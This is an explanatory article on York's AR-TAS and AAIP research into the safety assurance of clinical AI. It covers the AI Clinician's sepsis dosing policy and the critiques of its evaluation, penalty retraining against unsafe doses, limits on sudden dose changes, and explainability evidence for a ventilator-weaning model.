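# Clinical AI case studies from the University of York's AR-TAS programme: sepsis treatment, explainability and clinician responsibility

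## The York programme, its clinical partners and the safety case

Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) is a University of York research project on how to establish who is responsible for what autonomous systems do. It covers self-driving cars and farm robots as well as medicine. The hospital systems it considers are mostly clinical decision support systems, which give a clinician information or a recommendation about a patient but leave the decision to the clinician. In related work, some of which predated AR-TAS, York's engineers, lawyers and philosophers worked with doctors on several such systems. One was the AI Clinician, a program from Imperial College London that recommends fluid and drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Another was a model for deciding when a patient can come off a ventilator.

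### Tracing and allocating responsibility

Suppose a doctor follows a dose recommendation from a system the hospital bought, and the patient is harmed. The doctor did not write the software, its developer never saw the patient, someone else chose the training data, and someone at the hospital approved the purchase. The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* page distinguishes between tracing responsibility and allocating it. Tracing responsibility means following the system's decision or its outcome back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users, and understanding what led to it. Allocating responsibility happens in advance and means settling who has which duties over the life of the system, and who would be legally liable or morally responsible for a given outcome.

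The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* page describes the project's primary output as a "responsibility assurance case", which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the people concerned have traced and allocated responsibility sufficiently and completely. Doing this completely is difficult because, as York says, the systems and the organisations around them are so complex that individual contributions are hard to tell apart. York also says that delegating tasks that call for ethical judgement can open "responsibility gaps", where no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible.

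UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national public funder, funded the programme. In February 2021 it opened a £3 million call for multidisciplinary research on responsibility for autonomous systems, with awards of £400,000 to £700,000 (UKRI, 2021). York won £700,000 later that year, under grant EP/W011239/1. The University of York's announcement, *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities*, gave the project a term of 30 months, which would put its end in 2024. Philosophers and lawyers would first clarify the concepts. Engineers would then adapt their methods for assuring high-risk systems to produce a procedure that others could apply, and the project would evaluate it with real-world case studies. Ibrahim Habli, who led the project, said it was "about trust and transparency not blame".

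### The people and the hospital

Habli is a safety engineer who has worked with the National Health Service (NHS) on the safety of digital systems since 2015. The University of York's *Project team* page lists him with John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at York since 1987, and Phillip Morgan, a lawyer. Morgan specialises in accidents involving autonomous systems and in vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers legally responsible for their employees' wrongdoing. Zoe Porter, an ethicist, works on moral responsibility for what autonomous systems do. The investigators also included Paul Noordhof, a philosopher who works on causation; Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher; and Philippa Ryan, a software safety engineer.

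Two people central to the clinical work, Yan Jia and Tom Lawton, are not on that list. Jia is a computer scientist at York who has worked on sepsis, weaning patients from ventilators and cancer diagnosis. In her doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), she used three clinical case studies to examine whether established safety engineering still works for machine-learning models. She concluded that it does, and that machine learning can also help safety engineers. Habli supervised the thesis with Lawton, a consultant in critical care at Bradford Teaching Hospitals. Lawton is also Bradford's head of clinical AI and, according to his biography at HSJ, a health-service trade publication, an honorary visiting professor of computer science at York. The formal partners of AR-TAS included his hospital trust, NHS Digital and Ufonia, a company whose conversational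 AI the NHS uses.

### Which programme stands behind which study

It is easy to credit AR-TAS with work that others paid for because the names overlap. Much of the clinical research belongs to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), an older and far larger venture that ran from 2018 to 2024. University of York (2017) announced it as a £12 million partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, has the same two partners and is worth £10 million, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page. McDermid directs the Centre and Habli is its research director.

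AAIP funded "demonstrator" projects, in which outside teams tried safety methods on real systems. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* page describes one with Imperial College London. That project produced the safety study reported in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). Jia and Habli were its York authors. Lawton did not co-write it, but he did co-write an earlier sepsis paper with Jia, Habli, McDermid and John Burden, published in March 2021. UKRI's call was still open then, so AR-TAS cannot have funded that paper.

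A year before the call, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argued in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that AI developers and safety engineers should be included in any judgement of moral accountability for harm to a patient. AR-TAS addressed much the same question, with more disciplines and more funding.

The MPS Foundation funded Shared CAIRE, which tested ways for doctors, patients and AI to share decisions in simulated consultations. The foundation is part of the Medical Protection Society, which protects doctors and dentists, so it has an interest in where liability falls. The University of York's *AI in the real world* (2022) announcement describes the project as a collaboration between AAIP and Bradford's Improvement Academy, a patient-safety group within the trust. A related paper, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues,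 2024), has authors from Bradford and from York's computer science department, law school and AAIP. Three of them, Morgan, Porter and Habli, were AR-TAS investigators, though that does not make the paper an AR-TAS product.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), the project's main conceptual paper, does list the grant number in its acknowledgements. It separates several senses of "responsible" and offers a way to diagram them. Its worked example is a fictitious collision at sea between a crewless vessel and a crewed one. The paper does not test its method on a patient, so the clinical evidence has to come largely from the neighbouring programmes.

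### Hazards, requirements and safety cases

All of these studies use the vocabulary of safety engineering, which is easiest to learn from a simple machine such as an infusion pump. The pump pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate. If the tubing kinks while the pump is giving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, the hazard is that the drug has stopped and nobody knows. No harm has happened yet, and a passing nurse may still fix the problem. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. To reduce the risk, the manufacturer writes a safety requirement that the pump shall sound an alarm within ten seconds of the line pressure passing a fixed limit.

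Verification means checking that the pump meets that requirement, which an engineer can do by clamping the tube a thousand times and timing the alarm. Validation means checking that the requirement is the right one. At a slow flow rate, pressure builds slowly behind a kink, so the alarm may sound within its ten seconds but many minutes after the drug stopped reaching the patient. The invented pump therefore passes verification but fails validation. Most problems with clinical machine learning are also validation problems.

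A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The setting matters because a pump that is safe in intensive care, with a nurse at the bedside, may not be safe on a ward where one nurse looks after eight patients. Habli and colleagues add that writing a safety case forces people to state their unspoken assumptions, which a reviewer can then challenge.

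Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims and their support. The top box would hold the claim that the pump is acceptably safe for giving vasopressors in intensive care. Below it, a strategy would split the argument by hazard, and one branch would hold the claim that staff learn of a blockage in time. The clamp tests and a trial on the unit would sit at the bottom as evidence. Other symbols show context and assumptions, for instance that a nurse is always within earshot, and a diamond marks a branch not yet developed.

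### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adapted this approach to components that learn from data. Jia and Habli co-wrote it. AMLAS has six stages that run alongside the model's development, and the team ends each one by filling in a ready-made argument pattern.

1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements fall on the machine-learning component. For a cancer screening tool, that depends partly on how closely an independent clinician checks its output.
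2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns those into properties it can measure in a model, such as true-positive and false-positive rates, and validates them through expert review or simulation.
3. **Data management.** The team specifies what data it needs and gathers separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Hawkins and colleagues give a warning example: a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure learnt from data in which 93.6% of the patients were male.
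4. **Model learning.** Developers build the model, test it and try again.
5. **Model verification.** The team checks the model against the safety requirements from the second stage.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the wider system and tests the two together.

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows that a model misses its requirements under some conditions, the team may need more data, a different model or a new requirement. The method also involves considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, lists 34 items of safety evidence.

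AMLAS does not set an acceptable level of risk. The team has to get that figure from regulators or from experts in the field. The guidance deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions lead to good outcomes. Hawkins and colleagues thought their guidance might also help with reinforcement learning, especially with requirements and data. Festor and colleagues applied only part of it to the AI Clinician. They did not address field testing, and they left data management to the system's original publication.

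### Why machine learning strains the method

Before machine learning, safety-critical medical software mostly did narrow jobs. Habli and colleagues give the examples of infusion pumps and pacemakers, whose functions engineers can define precisely enough to predict their behaviour. Nobody can define sepsis treatment that precisely. Intensive care units traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluids first and vasopressors if fluids did not work. Doctors now doubt that a single target suits every patient, and they still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. Practice varies between clinicians, including between the doctors who set the plan and the nurses who adjust it minute by minute. When Festor and colleagues looked for limits to impose on the AI Clinician, they found no expert consensus and no simulator good enough to explore those limits without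 endangering patients. A team can still verify that a model meets a written requirement, but validating the requirement itself is much harder when experts disagree about what it should be.

Hawkins and colleagues call the distance between what people intend and what the written requirements capture a "semantic gap". In ordinary medicine, a qualified person fills this gap case by case, and society accepts vague thresholds because someone accountable interprets them. When software interprets them instead, someone has to set the thresholds during design. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid a patient loses through the skin and breath, which is not measured and so is not in the electronic record. Without that information, the software could meet its specification perfectly and still recommend more fluid for a patient whom any doctor in the room can see is waterlogged.

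Opacity makes this worse. An engineer can read the code behind a pump's alarm and see why it sounds, but many learnt models produce outputs that even their designers cannot explain. The safety argument therefore has to rely more on test results, and tests are weakest on the rare events that matter most for safety. The clinician's presence is only a partial safeguard. Habli and colleagues point out that a doctor who works out the treatment independently every time gains little from the tool, while one who accepts its advice blindly no longer provides the check on which the safety case relies. Clinicians may also change how they work once the tool arrives, which can invalidate assumptions made before deployment. In their 2020 paper, Habli and colleagues therefore called for safety cases that developers keep revising while the system is in use.

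Without an agreed specification, developers tend to use the data as one. The sepsis and ventilator studies used data from MIMIC-III, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) describe in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* as a single-hospital collection of vital signs, medications, laboratory results, clinical notes and survival data. According to *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*, it covers more than 60,000 admissions of 46,000 anonymised patients to the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. It records the treatment that patients received, which was not necessarily the treatment they should have had.

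## Deciding what counts as an unsafe sepsis recommendation

The AI Clinician learnt from those Boston records how to dose two treatments for sepsis, intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Sepsis relaxes the blood vessels, so blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little oxygen. Fluid refills the circulation, while vasopressors narrow the vessels. If fluid alone cannot maintain blood pressure, the patient has septic shock, which Habli and colleagues say has a hospital mortality of over 40%. Excess fluid accumulates in the body and contributes to organ failure, and too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke.

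### How the AI Clinician learns

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe the system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They took 17,083 intensive care admissions and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and fluids received. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, or "states". In each state the program could choose among 25 actions, which combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor, including none of either.

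The program then counted how often patients in a given state, after a given action, moved to each of the other states, left hospital or died. Together, these counts form a simulated intensive care unit. Survival to 90 days after admission earned a reward of +100, and death earned −100. A discount factor of 0.99 per step made later rewards count slightly less. Starting from random choices, the program revised the action for each state until no change would raise the expected reward. The finished policy contains one recommended pair of doses for each state.

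As a safety measure, Komorowski and colleagues removed any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the records. This excludes rare actions but would keep a dangerous action that doctors take often. The resulting policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second database of 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have recommended them 30% of the time.

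### Estimating the value of an untried policy

No hospital had treated anyone according to this policy, so the developers estimated its results from records of what doctors did, an approach called off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors chose what the AI would have chosen. The developers assumed that the AI would take its preferred action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. If the 24 share that 1% equally, the preferred action is about 2,400 times as likely as any other, so a single disagreement between doctor and AI can remove nearly all of a patient's weight. In the second database, the doctors' policy had a median value of 56.9 and the AI's policy had 84.5.

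Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged this comparison in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found that in most of the developers' 500 versions of the model, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors. They argued that this happened because a patient who dies despite good care counts against the doctors, but hardly counts against the AI if the AI would have treated that patient differently. The AI could therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases.

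Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can drop sharply and recover within one step. The record would show a vasopressor and a normal average pressure, and the program might learn to associate the two. The reward depended only on survival, so it would not correct that error. They built their own version of the system and showed it leaving a patient untreated through hours of low blood pressure.

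The developers replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They objected that their critics had trained a different model on a much smaller group of patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They were right that one patient's chart from that model is weak evidence about their own. They also defended the survival reward, because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can worsen survival. They explained that the method evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, who needed no drugs. Their own policy often recommends vasopressors, so they saw no such bias in its score.

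That reply answers the charge that the AI scores well by doing nothing, but it also confirms that a policy's score depends heavily on which patients happen to match it. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged a weakness in another result. Mortality had been lowest among patients whose average dose matched the AI's advice, but a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match. They stressed that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

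Converting the values into deaths gives another reason for doubt. An average stay in the Boston data lasted about 14 steps, so a survivor earns about 88 points after discounting. In the second database 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which would give the doctors a value of about 59 if stays there were of similar length, close to the published 56.9. By the same arithmetic, the AI's 84.5 implies a mortality of about 2%. The developers never predicted such a low rate, and they noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality. The score is more likely to be high because the method favours survivors than because the policy would save nearly everyone.

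### Four dangerous scenarios

Judging whether a dose is the best one requires knowing what would have happened under other doses. Festor and colleagues looked instead for doses that were plainly wrong. According to Festor and Komorowski in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the idea began when Jia, the York computer scientist, identified a hazard in the AI Clinician, its lack of hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions. The clinicians on the team then defined four scenarios covering extreme underdosing and overdosing of each treatment.

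The definitions use mean arterial pressure (MAP) and central venous pressure (CVP). CVP is the pressure in the large veins near the heart and is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Flagged treatment | Decision points with that condition | Flagged actions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
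| B | MAP above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP of 55 mmHg or less and CVP of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP of 75 mmHg or more, CVP of 15 mmHg or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Fluid above 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Clinicians took a flagged action at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times, nearly 7% fewer than the clinicians. After the team retrained it to avoid the four scenarios, it did so 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the clinicians. The original AI did significantly better than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, which was very rare, the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds.

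The statistical test treated every decision as independent, although successive decisions about the same patient are related. A more basic limitation is that these counts come from the records the program was trained on, so a new group of patients might give different results.

Scenario A accounts for nearly three-quarters of the clinicians' flagged actions, and doctors could easily have had a good reason for those actions. Festor and colleagues found that the patients doctors left untreated tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, a sign of less stress on the body. Doctors may have decided to tolerate low blood pressure in someone who was otherwise fairly well. The team also tried to exclude dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but expected that some remained. Scenario B has a similar problem, because doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after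 a brain haemorrhage.

In their York article, Festor and Komorowski call the scenarios "unquestionably dangerous". The study is more cautious and describes CVP as a poor proxy for the volume of fluid in the circulation. The scenarios also leave out many hazards. Jeter and colleagues had worried about vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure, but scenario B flags only the maximum dose when blood pressure is high. Festor and colleagues name other hazards that a finished system would have to cover, such as giving fluids rapidly to a patient with heart failure.

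### What a 30-point penalty does

To retrain the AI, the team subtracted 30 points from the reward each time a doctor in the records took a flagged action. They chose the size of this penalty by trial and error. According to Festor and colleagues, the penalties were the only change to the reward, so a patient's survival should still earn +100 before discounting.

Suppose a patient survives after 14 steps, but the doctor left a MAP of 50 untreated at the fifth. Discounted to the start of the stay, survival is worth about 88 points and the penalty subtracts about 29, leaving 59. If the doctor also left it untreated at the sixth and seventh steps, the total would fall to about 2. The program would learn to avoid the states and actions that led to this low total, even though the patient lived.

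The penalty discourages flagged actions but does not forbid them. At the fifth step, the gap between survival and death is worth about 183 points, so the program will still recommend a flagged action if it estimates from the records that the action raises the chance of survival by more than about 16 percentage points. Confounding can easily produce such an estimate, for example if doctors left the healthier patients untreated. A hard rule would remove the action from the list. Jia had identified the absence of such rules as the hazard, and the retrained AI still has none, which helps explain why it made 18,929 flagged recommendations.

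A hard rule would block the action even for the rare patient who needs it. With a clinician making the final decision, a penalty may be a reasonable compromise, but a safety case could then support only the claim that the system recommends these actions less often.

Festor and colleagues concluded that the AI had become safer while keeping its performance. They based the claim about performance on off-policy evaluation, which gave median values of 99.5 for the original AI, 90 for the retrained AI and 0 for the clinicians. These figures are hard to believe as estimates of survival. On the 2018 scale, a value of 99.5 would mean one death in 400 patients even without discounting. With discounting, 99.5 is higher than the value of any stay longer than one step, even if the patient survives. A value of 0 for the clinicians would mean that about half their patients died, whereas 90-day mortality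 in the 2018 training cohort was 18.9%.

The 2022 study may have used a different scale, which its main article does not give. If it didn't, the method probably failed in the way Jeter and colleagues described, by relying on a few patients whose treatment matched the policy and who survived. Either way, the gap between 99.5 and 0 does not show that the AI would save lives.

The drop from 99.5 to 90 is no easier to interpret, because the two numbers come from different reward functions. Penalties for one flagged decision in every three patients would lower the value by about 10 points per patient, enough to explain the whole drop with no change in survival. Worse survival could also have contributed. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties lower the value, and they did not try to estimate patient outcomes after safe or unsafe decisions, because of the same difficulties with off-policy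 evaluation.

### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

In all four scenarios, doses are judged one at a time, but a sequence can be dangerous even if each dose would be acceptable alone. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) had already studied this problem in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They adapted a related system by Raghu and colleagues rather than the AI Clinician itself. That system also learnt from MIMIC-III, but used a neural network in place of the 750 fixed states.

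The analysis began with the clinical workflow. A doctor would propose doses, then see the AI's recommendation and make the final decision, and a nurse would give the drugs. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers examined this process for hazards using five prompt words: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For vasopressors, "omission" meant that a patient receives no drug, while "incorrect" covered the wrong drug, the wrong dose and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. The team skipped "early" because researchers were still studying whether earlier vasopressors help.

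Sudden changes in vasopressor dose are dangerous. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so blood pressure can collapse if the dose drops sharply. A sharp rise can cause very high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change, including a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error and a doctor who accepts the change because the AI recommended it. Five of the causes were in the model's design and training. To control them, the team wrote a requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". Five more detailed requirements covered the model's inputs, reward, cost function, settings and the patients in its training data.

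Jia and colleagues defined a sudden change in dose as more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in one step. Among 2,160 patients kept out of training, doctors had made at least one such change for 60 (3%), while the original model recommended at least one for 756 (35%). The model chose each dose from the patient's current condition and had no input for the change from the previous dose. The team added that input, along with a term in the training loss that penalised changes above the limit. The modified model recommended at least one sudden change for 170 patients (8%).

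This is better evidence than the counts for the four scenarios, because it comes from patients the model had not seen. It also shows the value of analysing the workflow first, since a check of individual doses would have missed the problem. But the requirement sets no limit on how far the model can differ from clinician practice. The team considered it met at 8%, nearly three times the doctors' rate.

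The threshold for a sudden dose change also matters. The model's five vasopressor levels had typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min. A jump from 0 to the top level counts as sudden, but a jump from 0.04 to the top level, a change of 0.746, falls just below the threshold, even though it is hard to see a clinical difference between the two.

Jia and colleagues took clinical practice as the standard of safety, whereas Festor and colleagues counted thousands of clinical decisions as unsafe. A model that only has to match doctors may copy their common mistakes. Fixed limits can catch those mistakes, but they also flag decisions that doctors made for good reasons the database did not record.

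### Evidence since these studies

Neither study tested whether patients do better when doctors use the system. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds research for the health service, supported the AI Clinician's further validation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's later work in simulated intensive care. Simulation can show how doctors handle unsafe advice without endangering anyone, but cannot show whether the AI's doses improve survival.

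Systems that detect sepsis are further along in hospital use than those that recommend doses. A 2025 review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, describes a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not address it. Clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The same review reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model caught only 33% of cases in an independent test and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Detection is easier to check than dosing because researchers can compare an alert with the eventual diagnosis, but they cannot observe what would have happened to the same patient at another dose.

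The evidence for treatment remains thinner. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, concluded that most research on AI-guided fluid management was still retrospective. It supported using AI for decision support at this stage, but called for stronger evidence before any system treats patients unsupervised.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of critical care physicians, experts scored treatment combinations on a grid, with the highest score marking the best decision. These scores can distinguish a slightly poor dose from a dangerous one, which the yes-or-no flags of Festor and colleagues cannot. They still depend on expert judgement in a field where experts disagree. The study also used estimated policy values to compare the AI's recommendations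 with what doctors had prescribed.

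## What an explanation can show about a model's safety

Every few weeks, Tom Lawton, the Bradford intensive care consultant, tries an automated system for weaning patients off a ventilator, but he has never left it running for more than four hours. In the University of York's article *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, he says he turns it off because it eventually does something that makes no sense to him and cannot explain why.

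Lawton asked Yan Jia whether hospital records could help with the timing of weaning, and she trained a neural network to predict it. Jia, McDermid and colleagues then used that network in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022) to work out what explanations can contribute to a safety case, and concluded that they supply useful evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves. Lawton's hospital trust funded the work and AAIP supported it.

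### Explanations for regulators and for clinicians

Some models need no separate explanation. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learnt weight and adds up the results, so a reader can see from the weights how a faster heart rate changes the prediction. A small decision tree is just as easy to follow. Even these models become hard to read when they have many inputs of different kinds, as they often do in healthcare.

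A neural network has too many weights for anyone to read in this way, so developers use a second method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation, which describes what the network does. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single prediction.

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) matches these types of explanation to the people who need them. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model needs a global explanation before anyone uses it. A clinician deciding whether to act on a prediction needs a local explanation at the time, and a patient who wants to contest a decision needs one afterwards. Lawton wanted an explanation at the bedside, whereas the 2022 paper deals mainly with evidence for developers and regulators.

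### Choosing an opaque model

A patient on invasive ventilation breathes through a tube in the windpipe. Removing the tube (extubation) too early may mean doctors have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. Jia's model used 25 features from the MIMIC-III records to predict whether a patient would be ready for extubation in the next hour. The safety requirement was that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". It sets no limit on how early or late a prediction can be, so nobody can strictly verify that the model meets it.

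The team compared six types of model by their AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A model that scores each patient's readiness needs a threshold above which it calls the patient ready. With a lower threshold, the model correctly identifies more of the patients who are ready (true positives) but also labels more unready patients as ready (false positives). The curve plots this trade-off at every threshold. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The area also equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen ready patient above a randomly chosen unready one.

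A convolutional neural network scored 0.923 and logistic regression 0.827, so the network would correctly rank about 92 of 100 pairs of cases with different outcomes, and logistic regression about 83. Jia and colleagues say developers should prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well, but they judged this gap large enough to choose the network and explain it afterwards.

The comparison may overstate the network's advantage. A random forest combines many decision trees and usually performs better than a single tree, but here it scored 0.748 against the single tree's 0.808, so the team may not have achieved the best performance possible with the alternative models. AUC-ROC also summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not show how many patients the model would recommend extubating too early at the threshold a hospital would use.

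### Tracing a mistake to the training data

The team was unsure whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. Doctors may have extubated some of them too early, and a model could learn to repeat the mistake. The team trained one network without these patients and another with them, and overall accuracy differed only slightly. The team then picked a patient at random from the test patients on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures correctly predicted that this patient needed to stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready for extubation.

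To find out which training patients had contributed to the error, the team could have deleted each one in turn and retrained the network every time. Influence functions estimate the same effect without retraining. For a training patient *z* and a test patient *t*, the influence is

I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and θ is the network's trained parameters. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) describes how the loss on *z* changes as each parameter changes. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around θ. Multiplying the gradient by −H⁻¹ gives the shift in the parameters if *z* had slightly more weight in training. Multiplying that shift by the test patient's gradient gives the change in the loss on *t*. If the result is positive, more weight on *z* would make the prediction for *t* worse.

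Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had failed extubation. Among the most influential patients who had failed extubation, more had a harmful effect than a helpful one. The team therefore left these patients out and kept the first network.

This is weak evidence for the decision. It concerns one test patient, and if failures made up a fifth of the training data, we would expect about three in any 15 examples by chance. Leaving out the failures also removes examples of the hazard the model should avoid. The team could have kept them and labelled them "not ready", but extubation can fail for reasons other than timing, so some of those labels would have been wrong too.

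### A plausible ranking of features

To see which features drove the predictions, the team used a method called DeepLIFT. It compares each neuron's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input, then credits the difference to the input features. The reference here was an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every feature. Averaged over the dataset, the five most important features were, in order:

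1. the patient's level of sedation or agitation
2. the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in
3. the ventilator mode
4. the peak pressure as the patient breathes in
5. the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the airways at the end of each breath out, known as PEEP

This ranking fits clinical knowledge. An alert, calm patient is more likely to be ready, some ventilator modes do not suit a patient starting to breathe unaided, and the two pressures reflect how hard the ventilator is working. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The team checked the ranking against a published weaning checklist and with clinicians, and concluded that the model had learnt valid clinical associations.

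A ranking like this can reveal differences between models that performance scores miss. McDermid and colleagues compared two networks for the same task, with AUC-ROC values of 0.94 and 0.93 and accuracy of 86.5% and 87.1%. Those figures give a regulator no reason to prefer either network. DeepLIFT showed that age and gender were more important in the second network, and that several features a clinician would normally consider were less important. A regulator can use this difference to decide what to ask about, but McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because hiding characteristics such as gender from a model rarely removes bias and can increase it.

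The ranking is less clear evidence that the model has learnt to recognise when a patient is ready for extubation. Clinicians choose the ventilator mode, as Jia and colleagues note. They also set the oxygen and PEEP, and the patient's alertness depends partly on the sedatives they give. A doctor preparing to extubate will usually lighten the sedation, turn down the oxygen and pressure, and switch to a mode that lets the patient do more of the breathing. A model could predict extubation from these preparations without learning much about the patient's lungs, and its ranking would look just as sensible to a clinician.

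The difference would matter most when a doctor is slow to start weaning. The ventilator settings would stay high, so the model would keep predicting that the patient needs the ventilator and reinforce the delay it was meant to prevent. A partial test would be to retrain the model without the features that clinicians control and measure how far its AUC-ROC falls.

### Changing one patient's prediction

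The team tested robustness with counterfactual examples, which are inputs changed just enough to make the model give a different output. If a tiny change in one measurement can reverse a prediction, a faulty sensor could reverse it too. DiCE, the software the team used, searches for changes that are small, few, physically possible and different from one another.

The patient was a 78-year-old woman admitted as an emergency. The model gave her a score of 0.93, and a score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. DiCE produced three altered versions of her record, with scores of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Two changed five features and the other changed nine. Jia and colleagues took five changes as the minimum needed to reverse the prediction and concluded that the model was robust for this patient. They acknowledge that one patient cannot establish the model's robustness. The search also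 does not rule out that changing four features could reverse the prediction.

All three versions lower PEEP from 10 to 5, change the ventilator mode and add a successful breathing trial, which tests how the patient copes with little or no help from the ventilator. Clinicians set or order all of these, which again fits a model that follows clinicians' actions.

Two of the three versions also leave the woman on 100% oxygen, and in one of those the oxygen pressure in her blood falls from 124 to 108. Doctors normally want a patient to manage on much less oxygen before they remove the tube, and inspired oxygen is on the checklist that the team used to endorse the feature ranking. These two examples may be better evidence of a fault than of robustness. They also show that an explanation can help a reviewer find a problem that the AUC-ROC would not have revealed.

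Lawton likes counterfactuals for a different reason. He told the University of York that they could prompt him to think of ways to get a patient ready for weaning. This use needs care, because a counterfactual shows what would change the model's output, which may not help the patient. For example, lowering PEEP to 5 would change the score but would not heal the patient's lungs. Nobody had yet used the model in practice, and Jia and colleagues say that clinicians should form the plan from their own knowledge.

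### The results in the safety argument

The team set out its argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a system of boxes and symbols for presenting safety cases. The top claim is that the model meets the requirement for timely extubation. The claims below it follow the stages of development.

| Claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The data are accurate, complete, balanced and relevant | None presented | Undeveloped |
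| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | AUC-ROC comparison | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Incomplete: needs evidence on training settings, for example |
| The software is correctly built and gives repeatable results | None presented | Undeveloped |
| The model performs well | AUC-ROC comparison | Supported |
| The model has learnt valid clinical associations | Feature ranking, literature and clinicians' opinions | Supported |
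| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Incomplete: needs more patients |

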